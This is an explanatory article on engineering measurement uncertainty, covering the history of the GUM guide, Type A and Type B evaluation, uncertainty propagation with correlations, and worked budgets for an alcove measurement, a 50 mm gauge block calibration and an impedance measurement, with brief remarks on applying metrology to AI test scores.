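# Measurement uncertainty in engineering: how error budgets are built and combined, and what they offer to AI system assurance

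## What measurement uncertainty is and how it is evaluated

Measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains about a quantity's value after someone has measured it. Engineers and scientists state it as a number next to the measured value, so that users can judge how far to trust the value and whether it agrees with another. The common procedure in metrology, the science of measurement, is to list the sources of doubt, express each as a standard deviation, and combine the standard deviations by a fixed rule. The table that records this work is called an uncertainty budget. Many engineers call it an "error budget", a term they also use for the error limits that designers set for a machine's parts before building the machine.

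The procedure was developed for quantities such as lengths, masses and voltages, but the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), the body of eight international organisations that maintains it, does not limit it to them. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) counts even an essentially computational process as measurement, and allows the property of interest to belong to a virtual object. A language model's test score or an automated car's crash rate could therefore qualify. However, the process must include a comparison with a measurement standard, which is much harder to find for a test score than for a length.

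### Measurand, error and uncertainty

Suppose a householder wants a shelf to fit an alcove and measures the alcove's width with a steel tape. The quantity a measurement is meant to determine is called the measurand. The walls of an old house are seldom parallel, so "the width of the alcove" could mean many slightly different lengths. The householder has to choose one, such as the width where the shelf's front edge will sit. Any vagueness left in that definition is called definitional uncertainty, and a better tape cannot reduce it.

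The householder takes ten readings, in millimetres: 902.5, 901.5, 903.0, 902.0, 904.0, 901.0, 902.5, 903.5, 901.5 and 902.5. They differ because each time the tape sags by a slightly different amount, its end sits differently against the wall, and the householder reads the scale from a different angle. The mean is 902.4 mm.

The error of this result is the difference between 902.4 mm and the true width. It is a single signed number, perhaps +0.3 mm, but nobody can calculate it because the true width is unknown. A laser instrument would only give another measured value, very likely a closer one, with its own unknown error.

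The uncertainty is the householder's estimate of how large the error might reasonably be, given the scatter of the readings and what the maker of the tape says about its scale. It has no sign, and it describes what the householder knows about the alcove. The actual error may by luck be almost zero when the uncertainty is large, or it may be large despite a small stated uncertainty if the householder overlooked something. If the householder learns part of the error, for instance from a certificate showing that the tape reads 0.2 mm long, they should subtract that part and include the remaining uncertainty about the correction in the budget.

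The millimetres on the tape also have to match those on the carpenter's. The tape maker checks its tapes against a reference scale, a calibration laboratory checks that scale against a better one, and so on up to a national institute that realises the metre from its definition. Each comparison adds a stated uncertainty. Metrologists call this unbroken chain traceability, and it lets strangers make an alcove and a shelf that fit. JCGM warns that leaving out a source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty can break the chain or lead to a wrong decision about whether an item meets its specification.

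### How the common method arose

Laboratories long had no agreed way of stating measurement uncertainty. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to address the problem with the national standards laboratories. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 of them and had received 21 replies by early 1979. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) reports that almost all the respondents thought it important to have an internationally accepted procedure for expressing uncertainty and combining its components into one total, but they did not agree on the method.

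The bureau then convened experts from 11 national laboratories, who wrote Recommendation INC-1 (1980). This outline sorts components of uncertainty by how their values were obtained, expresses them all as standard deviations, and combines them by the usual statistical method for combining variances. The CIPM approved the recommendation in 1981 and reaffirmed it in 1986, but it left the detailed guide to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which was closer to industry and commerce. The resulting Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) appeared in 1993, and the version in use today is based on the 1995 text. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of the committee's January session, ISO counts 747 of its standards that refer to the Guide series.

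The main text has hardly changed in all that time. JCGM made minor corrections in 2008, and in 2017 it extended the name GUM to a whole suite of documents, in which the 1995 text counts as Part 3. Most of the revision has been to other parts. Part 6, on how to build the formula that links inputs to result, came out in 2020, and the new introduction, Part 1, in 2023. Part 5 followed on 29 July 2026, as ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026). It contains worked examples, sixteen of them in the draft, on subjects such as the acidity of a solution, national greenhouse gas inventories and the size of a tumour in a pixel image. A new version of the part on Monte Carlo methods was well advanced in January 2026. JCGM plans further parts on subjects including Bayesian methods and comparisons between laboratories, but most of this work is at an early stage. The 1995 text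 has now received its first amendment in thirty years, which deals with nonlinear formulas and is dated 2026 in *GUM*, BIPM's list of the guides.

A more basic disagreement is over what uncertainty means. The 2023 introduction describes it as doubt, much as a layman might, whereas the older definition makes it a parameter that describes the spread of the values one could attribute to the measurand.

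The Guide's working group also wanted the word "doubt" in the fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology*. Members of the vocabulary group hesitated to replace a mathematical entity with a non-mathematical one. At a joint webinar in July 2025, about 450 of some 900 participants gave an opinion. According to JCGM, two thirds favoured the new definition, and half also asked for more justification. The vocabulary group kept the old wording in its draft, and the ballot on ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* opened on 21 April 2026. The outcome will not change any calculations, but the newer wording allows for doubt that nobody has been able to express as a standard deviation.

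The Guide's working group has also begun to look at artificial intelligence. It held a workshop in November 2025 and concluded that metrologists and AI developers need a shared terminology and that uncertainty is relevant when an AI system classifies things.

### Type A and Type B evaluation

A standard uncertainty is doubt about a value, expressed as a standard deviation. The householder has two sources of doubt, the scatter of the readings and the scale of the tape, and needs a different method to express each as a standard deviation.

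The scatter is in the data. With n readings xₖ and mean x̄, the standard deviation of a single reading is

s = √[ Σ(xₖ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ],

which comes to 0.94 mm for the ten readings. The mean fluctuates less than a single reading does, because high and low readings partly cancel. Its standard deviation is s/√n, here 0.94/√10 = 0.30 mm. Finding a standard uncertainty by statistical analysis of repeated observations is a Type A evaluation. The formula assumes that the readings are independent. If the householder remembers the last reading and leans towards it, s comes out too small, and the arithmetic gives no warning.

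The ten readings contain no information about the accuracy of the tape's scale, because the same scale produced all of them. For that, the householder can use the maker's guarantee that the first metre is accurate to within ±0.5 mm. Finding a standard uncertainty by any means other than the statistics of repeated observations is called a Type B evaluation. It may use a specification, a certificate, a handbook, earlier experience or expert judgement. A certificate is often the simplest case, because it quotes an interval and the factor by which the laboratory multiplied its standard uncertainty. The reader divides the half-width of the interval by that factor to recover the standard uncertainty.

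For a pair of limits ±a, the standard deviation depends on how probable the values between them are. If the householder has no reason to think any of these values more likely than another, the distribution is a rectangle of width 2a and height 1/(2a). Its variance is the average of x² between −a and a, which is a²/3, so the standard uncertainty is a/√3. Two other shapes are also common.

| Shape between −a and +a | Standard uncertainty | With a = 0.5 mm | Typical use |
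|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | a/√3 | 0.29 mm | Limits with no further information |
| Triangular | a/√6 | 0.20 mm | Values near the middle more likely, as in the sum of two equal rectangular effects |
| U-shaped | a/√2 | 0.35 mm | Values near the limits more likely, as with a temperature that swings to and fro under a thermostat |

The U-shaped distribution describes a quantity that varies as a sine wave of amplitude a, because such a quantity spends most of its time near the turning points. The average of the squared sine is one half, so the variance is a²/2. For the tape, the householder uses the rectangular distribution, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.29 mm.

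"Type A" and "Type B" name two ways of evaluating uncertainty. They do not mean random and systematic, although the example may suggest it. A systematic effect is one that shifts repeated observations in the same way. A laboratory could evaluate such an effect by comparing the tape many times with a much better scale and using statistics to find the mean deviation and its standard uncertainty. That would be a Type A evaluation. The flicker in the last digit of an electronic gauge is random, but an engineer who takes its size from the data sheet has made a Type B evaluation. The same component can also change from random to systematic. Scatter in a calibration laboratory's readings is random on the day of the calibration, but once the laboratory has printed the result on a certificate, the error is fixed, and everybody who relies on the certificate carries the same error into every later measurement.

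### Why the Guide treats both alike, and why it rejects "safe" values

JCGM explains in Annex E of the Guide why Type A and Type B uncertainties are treated alike. The rule for combining uncertainties operates on variances, and it holds regardless of the shape of the distributions or the origin of the variances. The distribution comes from observed frequencies in a Type A evaluation and expresses a degree of belief, based on the available information, in a Type B evaluation, but the standard deviation has the same role in the formula. If a laboratory reported the two kinds of uncertainty separately, its customers would have to devise their own way of combining them.

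Putting opinion on a level with data is partly justified because a standard deviation from a few readings is itself rather unreliable. For readings from a normal distribution, the relative uncertainty of s is about 76 per cent with two readings, 24 per cent with ten, and still 10 per cent with fifty. Good knowledge of an instrument can easily give a more reliable estimate, but this depends on how good the knowledge is. A tape maker has checked thousands of tapes, while somebody who guesses the limits for a novel instrument has no such record. Dividing the guessed limits by √3 still gives a number that looks just as credible as the tape maker's.

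Annex E also criticizes the habit of enlarging an uncertainty to be on the "safe" side. Understating an uncertainty leads people to trust a value too much, sometimes with disastrous consequences. But when it is overstated, customers buy more expensive instruments than they need, manufacturers scrap good products, and competent laboratories lose work. If every laboratory in a chain of calibrations adds an undisclosed margin, the margins accumulate, and the last user receives an uncertainty with no definite meaning and cannot take them out. The Guide therefore calls for the best estimate of the uncertainty, not one made deliberately small or large. Anyone who needs a margin of safety can add it at the end and state its size.

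### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Most results come out of a formula, so the standard uncertainties of the inputs have to pass through it. Write the formula as y = f(x₁, …, x_N), where the xᵢ are the estimates of the inputs and y is the result. If each input is off by a small error eᵢ, the result is off by approximately

c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_N e_N.

Here cᵢ is the sensitivity coefficient of input i, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. It tells how much the result changes per unit change in that input. The errors are unknown, but their variances are not. Squaring the sum and averaging over the possible errors gives the law of propagation of uncertainty:

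u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left side is the square of the combined standard uncertainty of the result. In the first sum, u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of input i. The second sum has one term for each pair of different inputs, and u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is their covariance, the average product of their errors. The covariance also equals r·u(xᵢ)·u(xⱼ), where the correlation coefficient r lies between −1 and +1.

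To combine independent uncertainties, engineers add their squares and take the square root. The reason is that the square of e₁ + e₂ is e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂, and when the errors are independent, the product e₁e₂ is positive about as often as it is negative and averages to zero, leaving only the squares. Two independent components of 3 and 4 units therefore combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5 units, rather than the 7 that simple addition would give. Squaring also makes large components dominate the total. Adding an independent component of 1 unit to one of 10 units raises the total only to 10.05, so an engineer with limited time should work on reducing the larger one.

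For the alcove, the formula is the mean reading plus a correction for the tape's scale. The best estimate of the correction is zero, with a standard uncertainty of 0.29 mm. Both sensitivity coefficients equal 1 and the two errors are independent, so the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.30² + 0.29²) = 0.41 mm, calculated from the unrounded values.

Covariance matters when the errors in two inputs share a cause. Suppose the householder measures two neighbouring alcoves with the same tape, and its scale shifts both widths by the same unknown amount, with a standard uncertainty of 0.29 mm. The shift counts twice in the sum of the widths, so the tape contributes 0.58 mm to the sum's uncertainty. Treating the two errors as independent would give 0.41 mm. The shift cancels in the difference between the widths, so the tape contributes no uncertainty there.

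According to the acidity example in the draft of ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, even professionals who measure pH rarely take correlations into account, which tends to make their stated uncertainty too small. The draft offers a remedy for one typical case but cautions that the correlation is hard to quantify.

The law is also limited because it replaces the formula with a straight line near the estimates. The 2026 amendment covers formulas that curve. Walter Bich, who leads the Guide's working group, gives an example in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)* (2025). An engineer measures the height h of a column of liquid with a scale that may lean from the vertical by a small angle β, so h = l cos β, where l is the reading. The best estimate of β is zero, which gives h = l, but this is too high on average because a lean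 in either direction makes the reading too long. The better estimate is l(1 − u²(β)/2), where u(β) is the standard uncertainty of β in radians. If that uncertainty is one degree, the correction is less than 0.1 mm for a reading of half a metre.

The Guide applied such corrections in some of its examples but did not mention them in its main text. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), the committee draft of the amendment, removes this inconsistency. For each input xᵢ, it adds half the second derivative times u²(xᵢ) to the estimate, provided the inputs are independent and normally distributed. JCGM expected the change to be very significant conceptually but to have little practical impact. For strongly curved formulas, metrologists use Monte Carlo propagation, in which a computer draws the inputs at random many times and records the spread of the results.

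Metrologists usually multiply the combined standard uncertainty u(y) by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty, U = k·u(y), which is the margin to allow on either side of the result. If the errors of the result follow a normal distribution, k = 2 gives an interval with a level of confidence of about 95 per cent. When a large part of u(y) comes from only a few readings, metrologists use the effective degrees of freedom to choose a somewhat larger k. The householder can now report a width of 902.4 mm ± 0.8 mm with k = 2, and should order a shelf of 901 mm because the lower end of the interval is 901.6 mm.

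### The floor under repeated measurement

With ten readings, the uncertainty was 0.41 mm. A thousand readings would not reduce it to a tenth of that, because the law of propagation combines the scatter of the readings with other sources of uncertainty that averaging does not reduce.

Each reading contains the width, an independent error with standard deviation s, and the error of the tape, which is the same in every reading and has standard uncertainty b. The mean weights every reading by 1/n. The squared terms in the law add up to (s² + b²)/n. But any two readings also have a covariance of b², because they share the error of the tape. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and together they contribute (n − 1)b²/n. The total is

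u² = s²/n + b².

Only the first term contains n in its final form. More readings shrink the scatter towards zero and leave b² where it was.

| Number of readings | Scatter alone, s/√n | Scatter and tape, u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 mm | 0.98 mm |
| 10 | 0.30 mm | 0.41 mm |
| 100 | 0.09 mm | 0.30 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.03 mm | 0.29 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.01 mm | 0.29 mm |

The two terms are equal when n = s²/b², which for this tape is between ten and eleven readings. Beyond that point most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tape, so further readings do little to reduce it. They can also mislead a householder who looks only at the scatter. After a thousand readings, the scatter alone gives an uncertainty of 0.03 mm, about a tenth of the correct figure, and the householder could not detect the mistake from the readings.

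Lowering the floor requires a different kind of information. The householder could have the tape calibrated and apply the correction on the certificate, which replaces b with the smaller uncertainty of that correction. Or the householder could borrow ten tapes and take one reading with each. If their scale errors are independent, the tape component of the mean's uncertainty falls to 0.29/√10 = 0.09 mm. This works if the tapes' makers use separate reference scales, but ten tapes from one production line may all carry the error of the machine that printed them, and averaging does not reduce the part of b they share.

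## Calibrating a 50 mm gauge block: a complete uncertainty budget

A gauge block is a small block, usually of steel, with two flat, parallel end faces a known distance apart. Machinists use sets of these blocks to check micrometers and set up machine tools, and laboratories calibrate the blocks against better ones. The Guide (JCGM, 2008) calls the block an "end gauge" and uses the calibration of a 50 mm one as the first worked example in Annex H. This calibration has nine sources of uncertainty, compared with two for the alcove, and the laboratory can evaluate only one of the nine from its own repeated readings.

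### A formula in differences

The laboratory puts the client's gauge and a standard of the same nominal length into a comparator, an instrument that measures small differences in length. It then adds the measured difference to the length given on the standard's certificate. The difference in the example is only 215 nm, so a comparator that reads one per cent too high would cause an error of about 2 nm. The same percentage error in a direct measurement of 50 mm would be half a millimetre.

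Gauges expand as they get warmer, so metrologists define the length of a gauge as its length at 20 °C. Let L be that length for the client's gauge, which is the measurand, and Lₛ the same for the standard. Let α and αₛ be their coefficients of thermal expansion, and θ and θₛ the number of degrees by which their temperatures differ from 20 °C. The comparator then measures

d = L(1 + αθ) − Lₛ(1 + αₛθₛ).

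Solving for L and dropping negligible products gives

L = Lₛ + d + Lₛ(αₛθₛ − αθ).

This formula is correct but awkward to use, because its inputs are correlated. Both gauges lie on the same test bed, so if the bed is warmer than the laboratory believes, θ and θₛ are wrong by nearly the same amount. Each temperature has a standard uncertainty of 0.41 °C, and a 50 mm gauge of this material grows by 575 nm per degree. If the two temperatures were treated as independent, they would contribute about 330 nm of uncertainty, ten times the total that JCGM calculates.

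JCGM avoids the problem by rewriting the formula in terms of the difference in temperature, δθ = θ − θₛ, and the difference in expansion, δα = α − αₛ:

L = Lₛ + d − Lₛ(θ·δα + αₛ·δθ).

The laboratory can treat these inputs as independent, so it needs no correlation coefficients. Its best estimate of both differences is zero, so the estimated length of the client's gauge is Lₛ + d, or 50.000623 mm + 215 nm = 50.000838 mm. The budget must still include the uncertainty in both differences, because the laboratory is not certain that they are zero.

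### The evidence behind each component

The standard's certificate gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.075 µm with a coverage factor of 3, so the standard uncertainty is 75 nm / 3 = 25 nm. For this laboratory, that is a Type B evaluation. The people who calibrated the standard may well have obtained much of the 25 nm from repeated readings, which would have been a Type A evaluation for them. JCGM discusses all such imported values under Type B for convenience but does not label the components in its examples, so the labels here are based on the definitions.

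The measured difference d has three sources of uncertainty. One is the scatter of the readings. The laboratory took five, and a standard deviation from five readings is itself uncertain by 36 per cent. It therefore uses the standard deviation of 13 nm from an earlier experiment, which made 25 comparisons of two standard gauges and so is uncertain by only about 14 per cent. The mean of the five new readings has a standard uncertainty of 13/√5 = 5.8 nm, which is a Type A evaluation. This value relies on the comparator behaving as it did in the earlier experiment, and on the client's gauge being as well finished as the two standards, since readings of a worn or scratched gauge might scatter more.

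The other two parts come from the comparator's certificate and are Type B evaluations. For random errors, the certificate gives ±0.01 µm (10 nm) at 95 per cent confidence, based on six measurements. With so few measurements, the factor for 95 per cent is 2.57 instead of about 2, so the standard uncertainty is 10/2.57 = 3.9 nm. For systematic errors, it gives 0.02 µm (20 nm) at the "three sigma level", so the standard uncertainty is 20/3 = 6.7 nm. The three parts combine to √(5.8² + 3.9² + 6.7²) = 9.7 nm.

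The 3.9 nm may not belong there, because JCGM warns elsewhere in the Guide against counting an effect twice. If the certificate refers to scatter that entered the comparator's calibration, the resulting error is now constant and the component is needed. If it refers to the ordinary scatter of the comparator's readings, the 5.8 nm already includes that scatter. Dropping the 3.9 nm would lower the final uncertainty by only about 0.2 nm.

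The next contribution comes from the difference in expansion coefficients. The laboratory estimates that this difference lies within ±1 × 10⁻⁶ per °C and has no reason to prefer any value in that range, so it assumes a rectangular distribution and divides by √3 to get 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C. The mean temperature of the bed is 19.9 °C, so the gauges are 0.1 °C from the reference temperature, and the contribution is 50 mm × 0.1 °C × 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C = 2.9 nm.

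The two gauges should have the same temperature, but the laboratory allows for a difference of up to 0.05 °C either way. That gives a standard uncertainty of 0.029 °C, which contributes 16.6 nm at 575 nm per degree. This component and the one for the expansion coefficients are both Type B evaluations, based on limits that somebody judged reasonable.

The expansion coefficient of the standard and the temperature of the bed are also uncertain. The coefficient is 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ per °C with limits of ±2 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per °C. The mean temperature of the bed has a standard uncertainty of 0.2 °C, and the thermostat makes the temperature swing by 0.5 °C about that mean, which adds 0.5/√2 = 0.35 °C. These combine to give the 0.41 °C used above. Both sensitivity coefficients are zero, because a warmer bed lengthens both gauges equally if they expand at the same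 rate, and the size of the expansion coefficient doesn't matter if they are at the same temperature.

### The budget

The budget table usually has a row for each source of uncertainty, listing its standard uncertainty, its sensitivity coefficient and their product, which is the source's contribution to the uncertainty of the result. The column for degrees of freedom is needed only to calculate the expanded uncertainty.

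| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the standard | B | 25 nm | 1 | 25 nm | 18 |
| Measured difference, total | A and B | 9.7 nm | 1 | 9.7 nm | 25.6 |
| – scatter of the readings | A | 5.8 nm | | | 24 |
| – random effects of the comparator | B | 3.9 nm | | | 5 |
| – systematic effects of the comparator | B | 6.7 nm | | | 8 |
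| Difference in expansion coefficients | B | 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C | −Lₛθ | 2.9 nm | 50 |
| Difference in temperature | B | 0.029 °C | −Lₛαₛ | 16.6 nm | 2 |
| Expansion coefficient of the standard | B | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per °C | 0 | 0 | – |
| Temperature of the bed | B | 0.41 °C | 0 | 0 | – |
| Combined standard uncertainty | | | | 32 nm | 16 |

The rows are independent, so the laboratory adds the squares of the contributions:

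u²(L) = 25² + 9.7² + 2.9² + 16.6² = 1,002 nm²,

where JCGM has carried more digits than it prints. The square root is 31.7 nm, which JCGM rounds to 32 nm. GTC's *Gauge block measurement (GUM H1)*, a worked example for a software package that does such calculations automatically, arrives at the same length and the same 32 nm.

The calibration of the standard accounts for 62 per cent of the variance and the temperature difference for 28 per cent. The scatter of the readings, the only Type A component, accounts for about 3 per cent.

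### Degrees of freedom for a judgement

Suppose the client wants an interval with a level of confidence of 99 per cent. If the combined standard uncertainty were known exactly and the errors followed a normal distribution, the laboratory could multiply that uncertainty by 2.58 and report ±82 nm. But the combined standard uncertainty is itself an estimate, and if it is too small, the interval will be too narrow. The laboratory therefore needs a larger factor to reach 99 per cent on average. It can get this factor from the t-distribution using the degrees of freedom, which express how well a standard uncertainty is known.

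For a standard deviation from n readings, the degrees of freedom are n − 1. The scatter of the 25 earlier comparisons therefore has 24. For a combined standard uncertainty, metrologists calculate an effective number with the Welch-Satterthwaite formula,

ν_eff = u⁴(L) / Σ (uᵢ⁴/νᵢ),

where uᵢ is the contribution of source i and νᵢ its degrees of freedom. The fourth powers have a simple origin. An estimated variance uᵢ² with νᵢ degrees of freedom has a variance of its own, approximately 2uᵢ⁴/νᵢ. When the estimates are independent, these variances add up, so the estimate of the total has a variance of Σ 2uᵢ⁴/νᵢ. The formula finds the degrees of freedom that a single estimate of the same size would need in order to be equally uncertain.

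A judged limit has no number of readings from which to subtract one, so JCGM works backwards. A standard deviation with ν degrees of freedom has a relative uncertainty R of roughly 1/√(2ν). Solving for ν gives

ν = 1/(2R²).

The metrologist only has to judge R, the relative uncertainty of the standard uncertainty itself. If the 6.7 nm for the comparator's systematic errors is "reliable to 25 percent", then R = 0.25 and the degrees of freedom are ν = 1/(2 × 0.25²) = 8, the same as for nine readings. The limits on the difference in expansion coefficients are assumed to be reliable to 10 percent, which gives 50 degrees of freedom. The laboratory trusts its limits on the temperature difference only to 50 percent, which gives 2 degrees of freedom, the same as for three readings. If a metrologist regards limits as exactly known, R is zero and the degrees of freedom are infinite.

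The standard's certificate states 18 degrees of freedom, and the formula gives 25.6 for the three parts of the measured difference. For the whole budget,

ν_eff = 1,002² / (25⁴/18 + 9.7⁴/25.6 + 2.9⁴/50 + 16.6⁴/2) = 16.7,

which JCGM rounds down to 16. The t-distribution with 16 degrees of freedom has a factor of 2.92 for 99 per cent, so the expanded uncertainty is 2.92 × 32 = 93 nm. The laboratory can report a length of 50.000838 mm ± 0.000093 mm.

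Most of the widening from 82 to 93 nm comes from the limits on the difference in temperature. They contribute 28 per cent of the variance but 63 per cent of the sum in the formula's denominator, because the laboratory has little confidence in them. If the laboratory had judged them reliable to 25 per cent, the effective degrees of freedom would be about 32 and the expanded uncertainty 87 nm.

### A contribution hidden behind a zero

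The zeros in the table are not quite right. The temperature of the bed has no effect if the two gauges expand at exactly the same rate, but the laboratory does not know that they do. The row for the difference in expansion coefficients covers only its effect at the mean temperature, 0.1 °C from the reference. The bed is usually further from the reference than that, and nobody recorded its temperature during the readings. If the coefficients differ by 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C and the temperature is off by a further 0.41 °C, the gauges differ in length by another 50 mm × 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C × 0.41 °C = 11.7 nm.

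The law of propagation leaves this out because it varies one input at a time while holding the others at their best estimates. With the difference in expansion held at zero, changing the temperature has no effect on the calculated length. JCGM therefore adds two second-order terms, each the product of two standard uncertainties. One is the 11.7 nm, and the other, for the expansion coefficient of the standard and the difference in temperature, is only 1.7 nm. The combined standard uncertainty rises to √(1,002 + 11.7² + 1.7²) = 34 nm.

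An increase of 2 nm is small, but the table understates the effect of the difference in expansion coefficients. It lists this contribution as 2.9 nm, the smallest of the four, but with the second-order term it comes to 12 nm, more than everything connected with the comparator. If the bed's mean temperature had been exactly 20 °C, this row would also have contained a zero, even though the bed's temperature would still have swung by half a degree. The laboratory could easily remove most of the effect of the swing by recording the temperature at each reading. If only the 0.2 °C uncertainty of the mean remained, the second-order term would fall from 11.7 nm to 5.8 nm.

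### Finding the component worth improving

The budget also helps engineers decide which contributions to reduce. Halving a contribution uᵢ removes three quarters of its variance, so the total uncertainty falls from u to √(u² − ¾uᵢ²). The results below omit the second-order terms.

| Change | Combined standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 nm |
| Halve the scatter, by taking twenty readings instead of five | 31.3 nm |
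| Remove the scatter entirely | 31.1 nm |
| Halve the uncertainty of the difference in temperature | 28.2 nm |
| Halve the uncertainty of the standard | 23.1 nm |
| Halve both the uncertainty of the standard and that of the difference in temperature | 18.1 nm |

As with the alcove, more readings help little, because even an unlimited number would reduce the total uncertainty by just over half a nanometre. A better calibration of the standard would reduce it by more than a quarter, but may be expensive. Leaving the gauges on the bed for longer before measuring them, so that their temperatures even out, takes only time. The standard is the larger component, but the budget doesn't include prices, and a laboratory might reasonably start with the temperature.

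The standard's uncertainty also depends on how many comparisons separate it from the national reference. The National Research Council of Canada (NRCC) describes the usual arrangement in a worked example. A laboratory with many clients uses its reference standard to calibrate a working standard, then compares the working standard with the clients' gauges, which protects the reference standard from handling and wear. Both comparisons use the same formula, but the uncertainty of the second includes all the uncertainty of the first. If the gauge in JCGM's example became a working standard, the next gauge compared with it under the same conditions would have a standard uncertainty of √(1,002 + 377) = 37 nm, where 377 nm² is the variance that one comparison adds, assuming that the errors in the two comparisons are independent. The comparator's systematic error would probably be the same both times,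 which would raise the standard uncertainty to about 38 nm.

### How far the judged limits carry the answer

JCGM says that the examples in Annex H are simplified and that they and their data may not describe real measurements. A working laboratory would consider further sources of uncertainty, such as drift over months, slight compression of the gauge under the comparator's probe, and imperfect alignment. Each would get its own row in the budget, and several would again depend on judgement.

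The Welch-Satterthwaite formula is only weakly justified here. According to *An extension to GUM methodology* (2013), it suits metrology best when Type A evaluations supply the dominant components, because statisticians derived it for estimates from repeated observations. Type A evaluations supply only 3 per cent of the variance in the gauge-block budget. The 25 nm uncertainty for the standard probably does rest on a good deal of statistical work, since its certificate gives 18 degrees of freedom. But the 2 degrees of freedom for the temperature difference come from judging how reliable its uncertainty estimate is, and that estimate is itself a judgement.

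In its supplement on Monte Carlo methods, JCGM (2008) recalculated the gauge block's length by drawing all nine inputs at random more than a million times, which allows a partial check of the first-order budget. The simulation gave a standard uncertainty of 36 nm, compared with 32 nm from the budget. About half of the added variance comes from the second-order terms, which the simulation includes automatically, and most of the rest from the wide tails of the distributions for inputs with few degrees of freedom. The 99 per cent intervals are still almost identical, at 745 to 932 nm above the nominal 50 mm from the simulation and 745 to 931 nm from the budget.

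That agreement is partly luck. The budget leaves out the second-order terms, which makes its interval too narrow, but it also treats the temperature limits more pessimistically than the simulation does. In the budget, "reliable to 50 percent" means the standard uncertainty has a relative standard deviation of 50 percent, so it could easily be twice as large as stated. In the simulation, JCGM took the same phrase to mean that the limits must lie between ±0.025 and ±0.075 °C. On that reading, the doubt about the limits raises the contribution only from 16.6 to 17.3 nm.

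Neither calculation protects the laboratory if the limits are wrong. Suppose somebody handled one gauge shortly before the comparison and the correct limits were ±0.1 °C. The contribution doubles to 33 nm and the combined standard uncertainty rises to 43 nm. If the laboratory still trusts the limits only to 50 per cent, the effective degrees of freedom drop to 5, the factor for 99 per cent grows to 4.03, and the expanded uncertainty is about 172 nm instead of 93 nm. As with the error of the tape, the laboratory could not detect the mistake from the readings.

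JCGM recommends getting more data whenever a component based on judged limits contributes significantly to the result's uncertainty. Here the laboratory could fix a thermometer to each gauge. If the thermometers measured the temperature difference between the gauges with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 °C and at least ten degrees of freedom, its contribution would fall from 16.6 nm to under 6 nm. The first-order total would then be 28 nm and the 99 per cent interval about ±77 nm. The only large component left would be the uncertainty from the standard's certificate.

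## Correlated inputs and nonlinear formulas: two electrical measurements

The gauge-block laboratory avoided correlated inputs by rewriting its formula in terms of differences. When engineers cannot do this, they have to quantify the correlations. The second worked example in Annex H of the Guide shows how.

An alternating voltage applied to a component such as a coil drives an alternating current that lags behind the voltage. The impedance, Z = V/I, is the ratio of the voltage amplitude V to the current amplitude I. It has two parts, whose sizes depend on the lag, expressed as an angle φ. The resistance, R = (V/I) cos φ, relates to the energy the component turns into heat, and the reactance, X = (V/I) sin φ, relates to the energy it stores and gives back in every cycle.

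In JCGM's example, the engineer takes five sets of simultaneous readings of voltage, current and phase. The means are 4.9990 V, 19.6610 mA and 1.04446 radians, which give a resistance of 127.732 ohms, a reactance of 219.847 ohms and an impedance of 254.260 ohms. The example covers only the scatter of the readings, whereas a real budget would also include the meters' systematic errors.

### Why neglected correlation can err either way

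The five sets of readings give correlation coefficients of −0.36 between voltage and current, 0.86 between voltage and phase, and −0.65 between current and phase. When the voltage is above its mean, the phase usually is too, while the current tends to be below its mean. The first three rows of the table show how much each result changes when one input rises by its standard uncertainty.

| Input | Standard uncertainty | Change in R | Change in X | Change in Z |
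|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.0032 V | +0.082 Ω | +0.141 Ω | +0.163 Ω |
| Current | 0.0095 mA | −0.062 Ω | −0.106 Ω | −0.122 Ω |
| Phase | 0.00075 rad | −0.165 Ω | +0.096 Ω | 0 |
| Combined, ignoring correlation | | 0.195 Ω | 0.201 Ω | 0.204 Ω |
| Combined, with correlation | | 0.071 Ω | 0.295 Ω | 0.236 Ω |

An engineer who ignores the correlations overstates the uncertainty of the resistance almost threefold and understates that of the reactance by a third. The third set of readings shows why. Its voltage is 0.006 V above the mean, its current 0.021 mA below and its phase 0.0023 radians above. All three deviations raise the reactance, by 0.26, 0.23 and 0.30 ohms, for a total of 0.80 ohms. For the resistance, the voltage and current deviations contribute +0.15 and +0.14 ohms, but the phase deviation contributes −0.51 ohms, so the net change is only −0.22 ohms.

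In the law of propagation, each pair of inputs adds a term 2cᵢcⱼ·r·u(xᵢ)·u(xⱼ), whose sign depends on the correlation coefficient and both sensitivity coefficients. For the resistance, the squared terms add up to 0.0378 Ω². The voltage-current term adds 0.0036 Ω², but the voltage-phase and current-phase terms subtract 0.0233 Ω² and 0.0131 Ω², which leaves a variance of 0.0050 Ω² and a standard uncertainty of 0.071 ohms. For the reactance, all three correlation terms are positive. Leaving out the correlations would therefore overstate the uncertainty of the resistance and understate that of the reactance. Without any knowledge of the correlations, the engineer could only say that the standard uncertainty of the resistance lies between 0.02 and 0.31 ohms. JCGM's 2023 introduction to the Guide warns against omitting dependencies between inputs without justification.

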